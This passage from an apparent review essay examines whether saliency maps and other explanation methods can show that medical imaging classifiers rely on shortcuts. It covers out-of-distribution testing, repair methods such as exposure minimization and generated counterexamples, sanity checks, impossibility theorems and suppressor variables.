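One reply is that the objection about pixels does not apply to other kinds of data, such as health records, where each input has a name. Cinà and colleagues argue that if an explanation lists body mass index and glucose as the reasons for a prediction, a doctor may have enough to judge whether it makes sense. That seems right, and the asthma rule is a good example of an error that a doctor could catch this way. But this reply offers little help with radiographs, which most of the dispute is about.

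Another reply is that teams don't have to choose between explaining a model and testing it. Cinà and colleagues want thorough evaluation in every case, with explanations as an addition. They note that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can be out of date soon after they finish. A team that finds a model clinically implausible could drop it before spending money on a trial. This is a good argument for looking at explanations early, but not for skipping the trial when an explanation is plausible, and they don't claim that it is.

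Critics often compare models with drugs, because doctors prescribe some drugs on the evidence of trials alone, without anyone knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues reply that radiography machines are a better comparison, because only trained specialists may operate them, as they can fail in ways the operator has to control. They also observe that a model may become less reliable when its input data change. A model may therefore need retesting for every new scanner, while a drug does not need retesting for every new pharmacy. This difference supports repeated testing at least as much as it supports explanations.

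Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations, but defend them on other grounds. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI system and its saliency maps than with the system alone, because they were better at telling when to overrule it. This benefit comes from using explanations to flag individual errors, and it may not carry over to a new site. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that adding a score computed from heatmaps to the model's own confidence barely improved error detection, though they did not test doctors reading the maps.

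### Models that tie on familiar data

One argument against ordinary testing weakens both sides. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. These models may behave differently after deployment, even though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

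One of its medical examples uses ten models that read retinal photographs and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The developers had made no decision that could explain why some models performed better on images from the new camera, and the standard test set gave them little basis for choosing between the models.

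Explanations computed on familiar data can have the same problem as test accuracy, even though advocates of review see them as a possible way to separate ten models that test accuracy cannot. Lee and colleagues describe a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "male" and one that responds to "doctor" would look identical on that text. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

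Underspecification also limits an approval to the specific model examined. If a team tests one of the ten retinal models on the new camera and later retrains with another seed, it has to test again. A reviewer who approved the first model's heatmaps would also have to repeat the review.

### How far in-distribution accuracy carries over

Models that tie at home can differ elsewhere, but across a wide range of models, those that do better at home often do better elsewhere as well. The straight line that Miller and colleagues found in 2021 appears after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area to its left. Accuracies of 84.1% and 97.7% become 1 and 2. The line then has the form

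$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}}) + c .$$

With invented values $m = 1$ and $c = -0.5$, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy would have 69.1% accuracy on shifted data, and one with 97.7% would have 93.3%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. A strong correlation therefore means that in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data, not that models transfer without loss.

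Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line. The line explained 98% of the variance for satellite images from later years. For animal photographs from new camera traps, it explained 88% among models first trained on a large general image collection, but only 54% among those trained from scratch. The tumour slides and some artificial changes, such as added noise, were exceptions.

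Explanation scores need to predict better than the fit does. On the satellite images, they could account only for the 2% that the fit leaves unexplained, but the fit leaves much more unexplained on the tumour slides and the camera-trap images.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be less accurate on changed data. They used the tumour slides again, with ten networks that differed in their random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In some runs, they added a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. Among the retrained versions of most networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The penalty made this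 pattern much clearer because it produced models with a wider range of accuracies. Four of five other datasets showed inverse patterns to some extent.

They also explained why earlier studies had not seen this. When they kept only the models trained normally for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on the shifted data. A team that keeps whichever version does best on held-back data would discard the versions that do best at the new hospital.

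The invented hospitals show how both patterns can arise. Suppose a model follows the marker in a share $q$ of cases and otherwise reads the lesion with accuracy $L$. Its accuracy is then

$$A = 0.95q + L(1-q), \qquad B = 0.50q + L(1-q).$$

If several models all have $q = 0.2$ and $L$ ranges from 80% to 90%, accuracy rises from 83% to 91% at A and from 74% to 82% at B, a perfect positive correlation. If they all have $L = 90\%$ and $q$ ranges from 0 to 0.5, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5% at A but falls from 90% to 70% at B. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on whether the models differ mainly in skill or in their reliance on the shortcut. The gap between the hospitals, $A - B$, is $0.45q$ whatever $L$ is, so an explanation score that measured $q$ would provide information about the gap that in-distribution accuracy lacks.

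Wrong labels can also produce the inverse pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise mislabelled training cases and the data contain irrelevant features, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on changed data can become almost perfectly negative, and that larger scale can make this worse. Medical datasets are at risk because many use software to extract labels from radiology reports instead of having experts read each image.

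### When nobody has data from the next hospital

The main weakness of testing on changed data is that the right data may not exist yet. A developer may not know which hospitals will buy the model or which scanners they will use in three years. A hospital may have its own images but no labels for them.

There are several methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels. One compares the model's average confidence on the new data with its average on familiar data, and uses any drop to predict a drop in accuracy. Another measures how often separately trained models give the same answer. Both can work when a shift makes cases harder, because models then tend to be less confident and disagree more.

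Neither would catch the marker model. It is 95% confident on every radiograph at A, where it is right 95% of the time, and just as confident at B, where it is right half the time. A second marker model would agree with it on every patient. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares many such methods, found that they did badly on datasets in which a strong spurious correlation defined the subgroups. As a check, the paper also split a dataset of pictures by category, which creates subgroups without such a correlation. Five of the methods then worked reasonably well, with rank correlations that averaged between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the category. Label-free estimates are thus least reliable for the failures that explanation-based reviews are meant to catch. The STAMP score of Mahbub and Biswas needs no data from the new hospital, but it only ranks candidate models and does not estimate how accurate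 the best one will be.

Testing a model on a small labelled sample of the changed data is often better than reading explanations. With 100 labelled patients from B, the marker model would get about 50 right and the lesion model about 90, a difference far too large to be chance. Detecting a smaller fall in accuracy, from 90% to 87%, takes around a thousand labelled patients. If only one patient in twenty is ill, that thousand would include about 50 ill patients, so the estimate of how many the model misses would still be rough.

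Local testing also finds faults that a heatmap would not show, because they have nothing to do with which parts of an image a model uses. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network on NIH radiographs and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Its average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but the cut-offs tuned at NIH to turn its scores into decisions no longer worked. The share of oedema cases it flagged fell from 42% to under 1%, although its scores still separated patients with and without oedema well. A hospital could fix this by choosing a new cut-off from local cases.

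The same network's average AUC over ten findings was 0.893 in Hanoi, compared with 0.829 at NIH. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels are a likely reason, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. The result of an external test depends on the labels as well as the model, and nobody could have predicted the network's weaker result at Stanford from its good result in Hanoi.

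A developer without access to data from the next hospital can still alter the data in hand, by removing markers, changing the contrast or simulating another scanner. The result depends heavily on which change is tested. In Clark and colleagues' table, deleting the watermark lowered the shortcut-trained networks' AUC by 0.06, less than half the drop when the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs. Testers also have to think of the change first. Lee and colleagues suggest that studying a model's internals on ordinary data could help testers identify inputs likely to cause trouble and build a challenge set around them. In their own example from language, though, researchers exposed the shortcut without using any explanation, by showing that models could often judge correctly whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of the two.

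## The middle position: a review can fail a model but cannot clear it

Testing on changed data and reading explanations both cover only the cases somebody has collected or thought to create. Researchers who take the middle position therefore conclude from good explanations only that no flaw appeared in the cases reviewed. They treat a faithful explanation that shows a model relying on a hospital tag as evidence of a flaw, however good the other explanations look.

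Linhardt and colleagues set out this position in a 2023 preprint, later published in *Information Fusion* (2024). They argued that a user who accepts a model's explanations has no guarantee that the model is free of shortcuts, because the cases that would reveal one may be missing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the same point about heatmaps, some of which will look valid even for a model with a shortcut because not every input contains the feature the shortcut relies on.

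The buyer of the horse classifier was in this position. Another of Linhardt and colleagues' test cases suggests that a clinic could be too. The clinic might buy a network that classifies skin photographs. Some of the network's training pictures of harmless moles included a coloured patch, but none of the clinic's own few hundred photographs has one. The doctors might approve the network because its heatmaps highlight the lesions, and it could later misclassify a melanoma as a harmless mole in a photograph that includes a patch.

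The maps correctly showed what the network used in those photographs, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. Someone may even have planted the correlation deliberately, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists under data poisoning. An attacker would have good reason to choose a feature missing from ordinary review data.

### What 300 good explanations rule out

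Delzer and Bender note that a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for would need to inspect many heatmaps before ruling out a shortcut. Medical statisticians can calculate how many, because they face the same problem when nobody in a small trial has had a side effect.

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of cases would reveal a flaw, and that a reviewer looks at $n$ cases drawn at random. The chance that none of them reveals it is $(1-\pi)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean review, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the general formula as

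$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 300 cases and no flaws, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1%. A hospital that reads 50,000 images a year could still have up to 500 flawed predictions among them. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless because no side effects appeared.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every visible flaw. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before being reassured that they found none. If reviewers recognise only half of the flawed heatmaps, the limit doubles to about 2%. The scanner-texture model's maps look right every time, so a clean review sets no limit for that model.

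Rare features are easy to miss. If a marker is present in 0.1% of a hospital's images, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. The reviewer would need around 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer who already suspects markers can pick out the images that have them and review those first, but one who doesn't has to rely on chance.

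Both figures apply only to the population that supplied the 300 images. A shortcut that could affect one patient in a thousand at the first hospital could affect 600 in a thousand at a second hospital that puts the marker on 60% of its images. The 1% limit doesn't apply there, even though it was correct at the first hospital. If the first hospital never uses the marker, reviewing more of its images won't reveal the shortcut.

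### Weakening what the review did not exercise

Linhardt and colleagues proposed a remedy for a buyer who cannot obtain the missing cases. Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimization, roughly preserves the model's behaviour on the approved cases and weakens its response to everything else.

The method builds on a property of several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. These divide a prediction into shares that pass along the connections between units in neighbouring layers. In the simplest case, the share from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is $a_i w_{ij} d_j$. Here $a_i$ is the activation of the first unit, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, and $d_j$ reflects how much the second unit matters to the output. The new weight $w_{ij}$ is the one that minimises

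$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i w_{ij} d_j - a_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w_{ij} d_j)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the approved cases. The first term keeps the explanations close to the ones the user accepted. The second penalises the connection's strength whether or not unit $i$ was active, so a connection that the approved cases hardly used has little to offset the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, and assuming that $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, shows that every weight leaving unit $i$ should shrink by the same factor:

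$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A unit that responds to lesions might have a mean square activation of 4 on the approved photographs, so it keeps 4/4.1, or about 98%, of its strength. A unit that responds to coloured patches, which the approved photographs lack, might have a mean square activation of 0.01, so it keeps 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. The patch unit still becomes as active as before when a photograph contains a patch, but it passes on less than a tenth of its signal.

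The user's approval affects the final rule only by determining which cases go into the average, and the rule itself contains no heatmap. The method needs no retraining because a team can insert the factors as an extra layer.

One unit often responds to both a proper feature and a shortcut, so the rule must keep or weaken both. A second version of the method uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of units that vary most across the approved cases. It applies the same formula to these combinations instead of single units, then converts the result back. When the shortcut in a digit-recognition task was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower half, the unit-by-unit version lowered accuracy but the second version worked well.

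### How well the remedy works

Linhardt and colleagues tested the remedy on models with known shortcuts, using up to 700 images per class that lacked the shortcut feature. They then added the feature to every test image, so it no longer indicated the class. The table gives results for the second version of the method.

| Task | Shortcut in the training data | Result when every test case had the feature |
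|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three-pixel mark on 70% of the 8s | Original model lost about 30% of its accuracy, and the remedy recovered almost all of it |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | Coloured patches in some pictures of harmless moles | Accuracy rose by more than 10 points |
| Cartons against crates, envelopes or packets | Watermark and web address | Best method for two of the three pairs |
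| Mountain bikes against tandems | Grey frame around the picture | No gain |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | A set sentence at the end of 25% of positive reviews | Accuracy rose from 50% to 88.8% |

For the image tasks, they also tried other ways of using the clean images, such as training the network further on them or retraining only its last layer. These worked about as well on the digits. On the skin lesions, further training raised accuracy on clean photographs but barely changed it on photographs with patches. A model can evidently keep a shortcut after further training on data that don't contain it.

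In the main image tests, the researchers counted a clean image as approved if the model classified it correctly, and nobody judged any heatmaps. The results therefore show what the remedy can do with a clean sample, but not whether a person's approval of the explanations improves the remedy.

The mountain-bike result complicates the claim that a review can fail a model. That network responded to the grey frame, and a reviewer who saw the frame highlighted would have had reason to reject it. But Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the frame had only a small effect on the network's answers. If so, the repair lost more accuracy by weakening other features than it gained by suppressing the frame. A reviewer can therefore learn from an explanation that a model uses a shortcut without learning how much its accuracy depends on that shortcut.

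The remedy usually lowers accuracy on clean data somewhat. Accuracy on film reviews without the planted sentence fell from 92.4% to 90.1%. Accuracy on clean digits fell by about four points, although a milder setting would have removed the shortcut without any loss. The team could not have known this in advance, because it had no cases with the shortcut feature on which to measure the benefit. Linhardt and colleagues therefore chose the strongest setting that lowered accuracy on clean data by no more than 5%, and they suggest a limit between 1% and 5% as a rule of thumb.

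A more serious risk is that the formula treats all unfamiliar features alike. If the approved radiographs include no case of a rare disease, the units that respond to its signs will be as inactive as those that detect markers, and the remedy will weaken them too. Smaller samples generally made this worse in the experiments because they covered fewer of the features the model needed.

Linhardt and colleagues saw both effects in a network that detects blond hair in portraits. They approved 200 portraits with blond hair and 200 without, and required at least 75% of the attribution to fall where hair normally is. After the repair, the network recognised blond hair more often in men and in people wearing neckties. Heatmaps on new portraits suggested that this was because the original network had counted shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. The original network also improved on these groups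 when the researchers covered the bottom of each picture. However, the repaired network recognised fewer blond people in hats or in blurred pictures. The original had probably relied on weaker clues, such as make-up, when the hair was hard to see.

The remedy would not help with the scanner-texture model. Every approved radiograph contains the texture, so the units that respond to it are as active as those that respond to lesions in a sound model. Linhardt and colleagues also found that their method usually leaves some response to the shortcut. They suggest running the original model alongside the repaired one after deployment and monitoring where the two disagree.

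### Shortcuts inherited from models trained without labels

Many teams start with a general-purpose model that has learned to represent images without task-specific labels, and train a small classifier on top of it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) showed that the classifier can then inherit a shortcut that has little to do with the team's own data.

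They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match radiology images with their captions. The radiographs came from the NIH, which supplied only negative cases, and from a public GitHub collection, which had both positive and negative ones. The classifier scored 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative test images. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the 25 negative GitHub images. The 40% is a rough estimate because the sample is so small, but a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem.

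Kauffmann and colleagues then used a method that explains why a model represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 radiographs, the similarity between PubMedCLIP's representations came from text printed on both images. A team can carry out this kind of review before building any classifier and without knowing where the images came from.

Kauffmann and colleagues compared three general-purpose models on photographs of trucks. For CLIP, on which PubMedCLIP is based, two pictures of garbage trucks were similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the similarity came from the truck itself. To check these explanations directly, they then put a logo on every test image.

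| Model under the classifier | Explanation highlights | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with a logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Truck | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | Truck | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The explanations correctly identified CLIP as the model that would lose accuracy. But they would have been a poor basis for choosing among the three models, because CLIP was still the most accurate with the logos in place. CLIP's explanations were more useful for repairing it. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, its accuracy with logos rose to 85.0%.

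The two models with good truck explanations relied on a different shortcut in another task. In pictures of fish, they responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Reviewing either model's truck explanations would not have revealed this shortcut.

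A review using ordinary heatmaps might also have passed a model for finding manufacturing defects, which scored each product by how far its picture differed from pictures of defect-free products. Most of the attribution fell on the defects, with some scattered over the background. A second kind of explanation separated coarse patterns from fine ones and showed that the background contribution came mainly from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to better image-resizing software, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image beforehand removed almost all of this loss in performance.

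Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults less to the data than to how the models learn. For example, text in an image helps CLIP match the image to a caption, so training makes CLIP more responsive to text. If this explanation is right, a buyer could inspect the whole training set and still not foresee the shortcut.

### Searching for the missing cases

Defenders of explanations can reply that reviewers can create revealing cases that nobody collected, by using counterfactual explanations, which change an input just enough to alter the model's answer. If adding a copyright tag to a picture of a serious face makes the model answer "smiling", the new picture shows that the model uses the tag as a shortcut.

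Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turned this into a repair method. An image generator changes each picture until the classifier gives a different answer. A "teacher" (a person or a program) then decides whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, the changed picture is a counterexample, and the method adds it to the training data with its original label. The classifier trains again on the larger dataset, and the process repeats.

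They compared the method with five alternatives, using 1,000 images for each task except the last, whose dataset had 1,507. They measured average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for each class with and without the shortcut feature. A model that follows only the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Task | Shortcut | Original model | Best alternative | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
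| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues gave the alternative methods perfect information about which images had the shortcut feature, wherever a method could use it. Their own method ranked first on four of the five tasks without this information. They also tested it on two of the tasks with a perfect correlation between shortcut and class, and it remained effective.

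However, the teacher in the main experiments had an advantage because it was a second model trained on data without the artificial correlation. A team with such data could have tested its classifier on them directly. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the simple squares, where the person's answers also improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance performance, so the gains depended on correct judgments, not just on having more pictures.

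The search also depends on the quality of the image generator. With three older generators, the tumour classifier's score was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before the repair. A reviewer using one of them could have concluded that there was no hospital shortcut.

Inherited shortcuts remained a problem in these tests, even when a tumour classifier was built on UNI, a general-purpose model for tissue slides. The classifier's average group accuracy was 70.6% before the repair and 75.2% after. Even before the repair, it scored well above a network trained from scratch (55.3%).

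Generated counterexamples were again the most consistently effective repair in Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison when data were scarce and shortcuts were strong. Both had helped develop the method, so this is not independent confirmation. They also found that validation data often contained too few exceptions to the shortcut for a team to choose settings reliably. Linhardt and colleagues had much the same difficulty in deciding how strong to make their remedy.

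Generated counterexamples do not fully answer the objection about missing cases. In Bender and colleagues' tests, the images contained the shortcut feature, and only unusual combinations, such as a serious face with a strong tag, were rare or missing. The clinic in the skin-lesion example has no pictures with patches. A generator trained only on those pictures may never draw a patch, so the clinic would need a generator trained on a wider range of pictures or someone who thinks of patches.

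Bender and colleagues also propose using the teacher's verdicts to choose between versions of a model. They score each version by the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, and they argue that a high score indicates that a model will generalise well. This is close to claiming that passing a review predicts accuracy on changed data, except that the review now includes cases designed to expose the model's weaknesses. Their experiments measure the accuracy of the repaired models but do not test how well the score predicts it.

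## Does the explanation show what the model uses?

Rejecting a model because its heatmap highlights a hospital tag, or approving one because its heatmap highlights the lung, makes sense only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the model uses what the map highlights. Faithfulness seems to matter for forecasts of accuracy too, since Ying and colleagues found that accuracy rose with plausibility only when the explanations were faithful. Nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at a map, so researchers have tested explanation methods on models they had deliberately damaged and on shortcuts they had planted, and have worked out mathematically what people can learn from a map.

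### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data. If a saliency map looks the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed maps for a trained network, randomised its weights layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step.

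Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also produced the same maps throughout.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the plus and minus signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. A reviewer who looks at unsigned maps could easily miss the difference.

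In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network is no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a reviewer could have approved the network. The maps that failed these tests resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The sharp edges in a chest radiograph include the outlines of the ribs, heart and lungs, so such a map can look anatomically sensible whatever the network does.

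The 2018 tests can rule a method out, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task. As an extreme example, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score nearly as well as possible, because unrelated noise patterns hardly resemble each other.

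They also showed that a good map may change less than the test requires. Scrambling starts at the output, so the early layers stay intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to grass, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after scrambling. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods when the weights were random, but better when the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. A middling score is therefore weak evidence against a method, and a map that stays the same even when every layer is random is much stronger evidence.

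### An impossibility theorem

Reviewers want to know how the output would change if the marker were fainter or missing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that a large family of attribution methods cannot show this in general.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training set. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

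The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the reviewer is asking about, which a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a reviewer uses only the attribution score to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

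$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

This can happen in a model with a single input. Let $x$ be the brightness of a marker, with $x = 1$ in the reviewed image and $x = 0$ as the baseline. Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its score at $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score at 1 |
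|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved: $f(x) = x^2 - x$ | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Constant: $f(x) = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched: same as the curved model above 0.8, fixed at −0.16 below | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The curved and constant models have the same score, although only the curved model responds to small changes in the marker. The curved and patched models have different scores, although they behave identically at any brightness above 0.8. The score combines a model's behavior near the reviewed image with its behavior at the baseline, so neither can be determined from the score alone. For the family $ax^n - x$, which includes the curved model, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score can be misleading even on average. With $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

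They also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets, and found the true answers by varying one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Input gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of named measurements, but every method was close to chance on images. The image results are less relevant to a review because each feature was a single pixel, and reviewers judge whole regions. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features.

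The theorem concerns only the worst case, so trained models might still tend to have informative scores, although the experiments provide little evidence of this for SHAP and integrated gradients. All the usual methods describe linear models correctly. The input gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes, but removing a marker is a large change.

A reviewer can also skip the scores and query the model directly, by changing the feature and recording the output. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input, and the reviewer wants to detect an output change of $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range $\delta$ of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that $n$ random queries can do this without false alarms and with sensitivity

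$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features. Ten pixels that vary together need roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%, which is still feasible for a program. Lapuschkin and colleagues made queries of this kind when they edited the horse pictures. They knew to edit the source tag because a heatmap had highlighted it. Choosing what to test may be the best use for an explanation whose faithfulness is uncertain.

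### A faithful map that looks wrong

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead a reviewer who expects a good model to use only features related to the disease. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a case with two measurements. Let $z$ be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let $\eta$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with illness. The measurements are

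$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta .$$

$x_2$ alone doesn't help tell who is ill. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 is always right. An ill patient with a disturbance of −3 has an $x_1$ of −2, and a healthy patient with a disturbance of 3 has an $x_1$ of 2, so the healthy patient looks more ill on $x_1$ alone. Subtracting $x_2$ gives 1 for the ill patient and −1 for the healthy one, which are the correct answers.

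Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. Lighting or weather can also be a suppressor variable in photographs.

The input gradient in the two-measurement example is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so an unsigned map gives both features equal importance. The map is faithful because changing $x_2$ does change the output. With other kinds of noise, the unrelated feature can receive the larger weight. If the disturbance in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$ and the two have a correlation of 0.9, $x_2$ is weighted 2.7 times as heavily as $x_1$ in the best linear model.

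A doctor who knows that $x_2$ has no connection with the disease might reject this model. Switching to another explanation method would seldom help. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors, as can a common test of faithfulness that removes features and measures the loss in performance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark, found that many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot straightforwardly use importance maps to confirm or reject a model.

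This weakens the claim that a review can at least identify a model to reject, but the doctor's objection may still be right about another hospital. Suppose the disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. A model that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is 63% accurate, while the model that uses both measurements is 100% accurate. At hospital B, a different instrument supplies $x_2$, and its disturbance is just as large but unrelated to the one in $x_1$. Subtracting $x_2$ now adds noise instead of removing it, and the second model's accuracy falls to 59%. Rejecting that model would still have been a mistake at any hospital where the two disturbances match. The map at hospital A is the same whether or not they match at the next hospital.

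A reviewer can distinguish a suppressor from a marker by checking whether the feature is associated with the label in the training data. This check requires no explanation of the model, and some explanation methods include it. Wilming and colleagues examined one that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output and gives $x_2$ a score of zero. The resulting map would satisfy the doctor, but it would not show the dependence on $x_2$ that causes the failure at hospital B.

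### Explanations that rely on unnatural inputs

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and the erasure tests of faithfulness all remove parts of the input. The altered input, such as a radiograph with a grey square over the heart, is often unlike anything in the training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, software replaces the word with a placeholder and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on the random starting weights and on technical settings. Suppose two versions of the model differ only in their random seed, and both are 90% confident that "excellent" is positive.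 If the first is 50% confident that the placeholder is positive and the second is 85% confident, the word's measured importance is 40 points in the first and 5 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues object that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, when part of the score reflects chance. Earlier critics had worried instead that nobody could tell whether removing part of an input lowered the model's confidence because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this worry is misplaced, since for a given trained model the removal did change the output.

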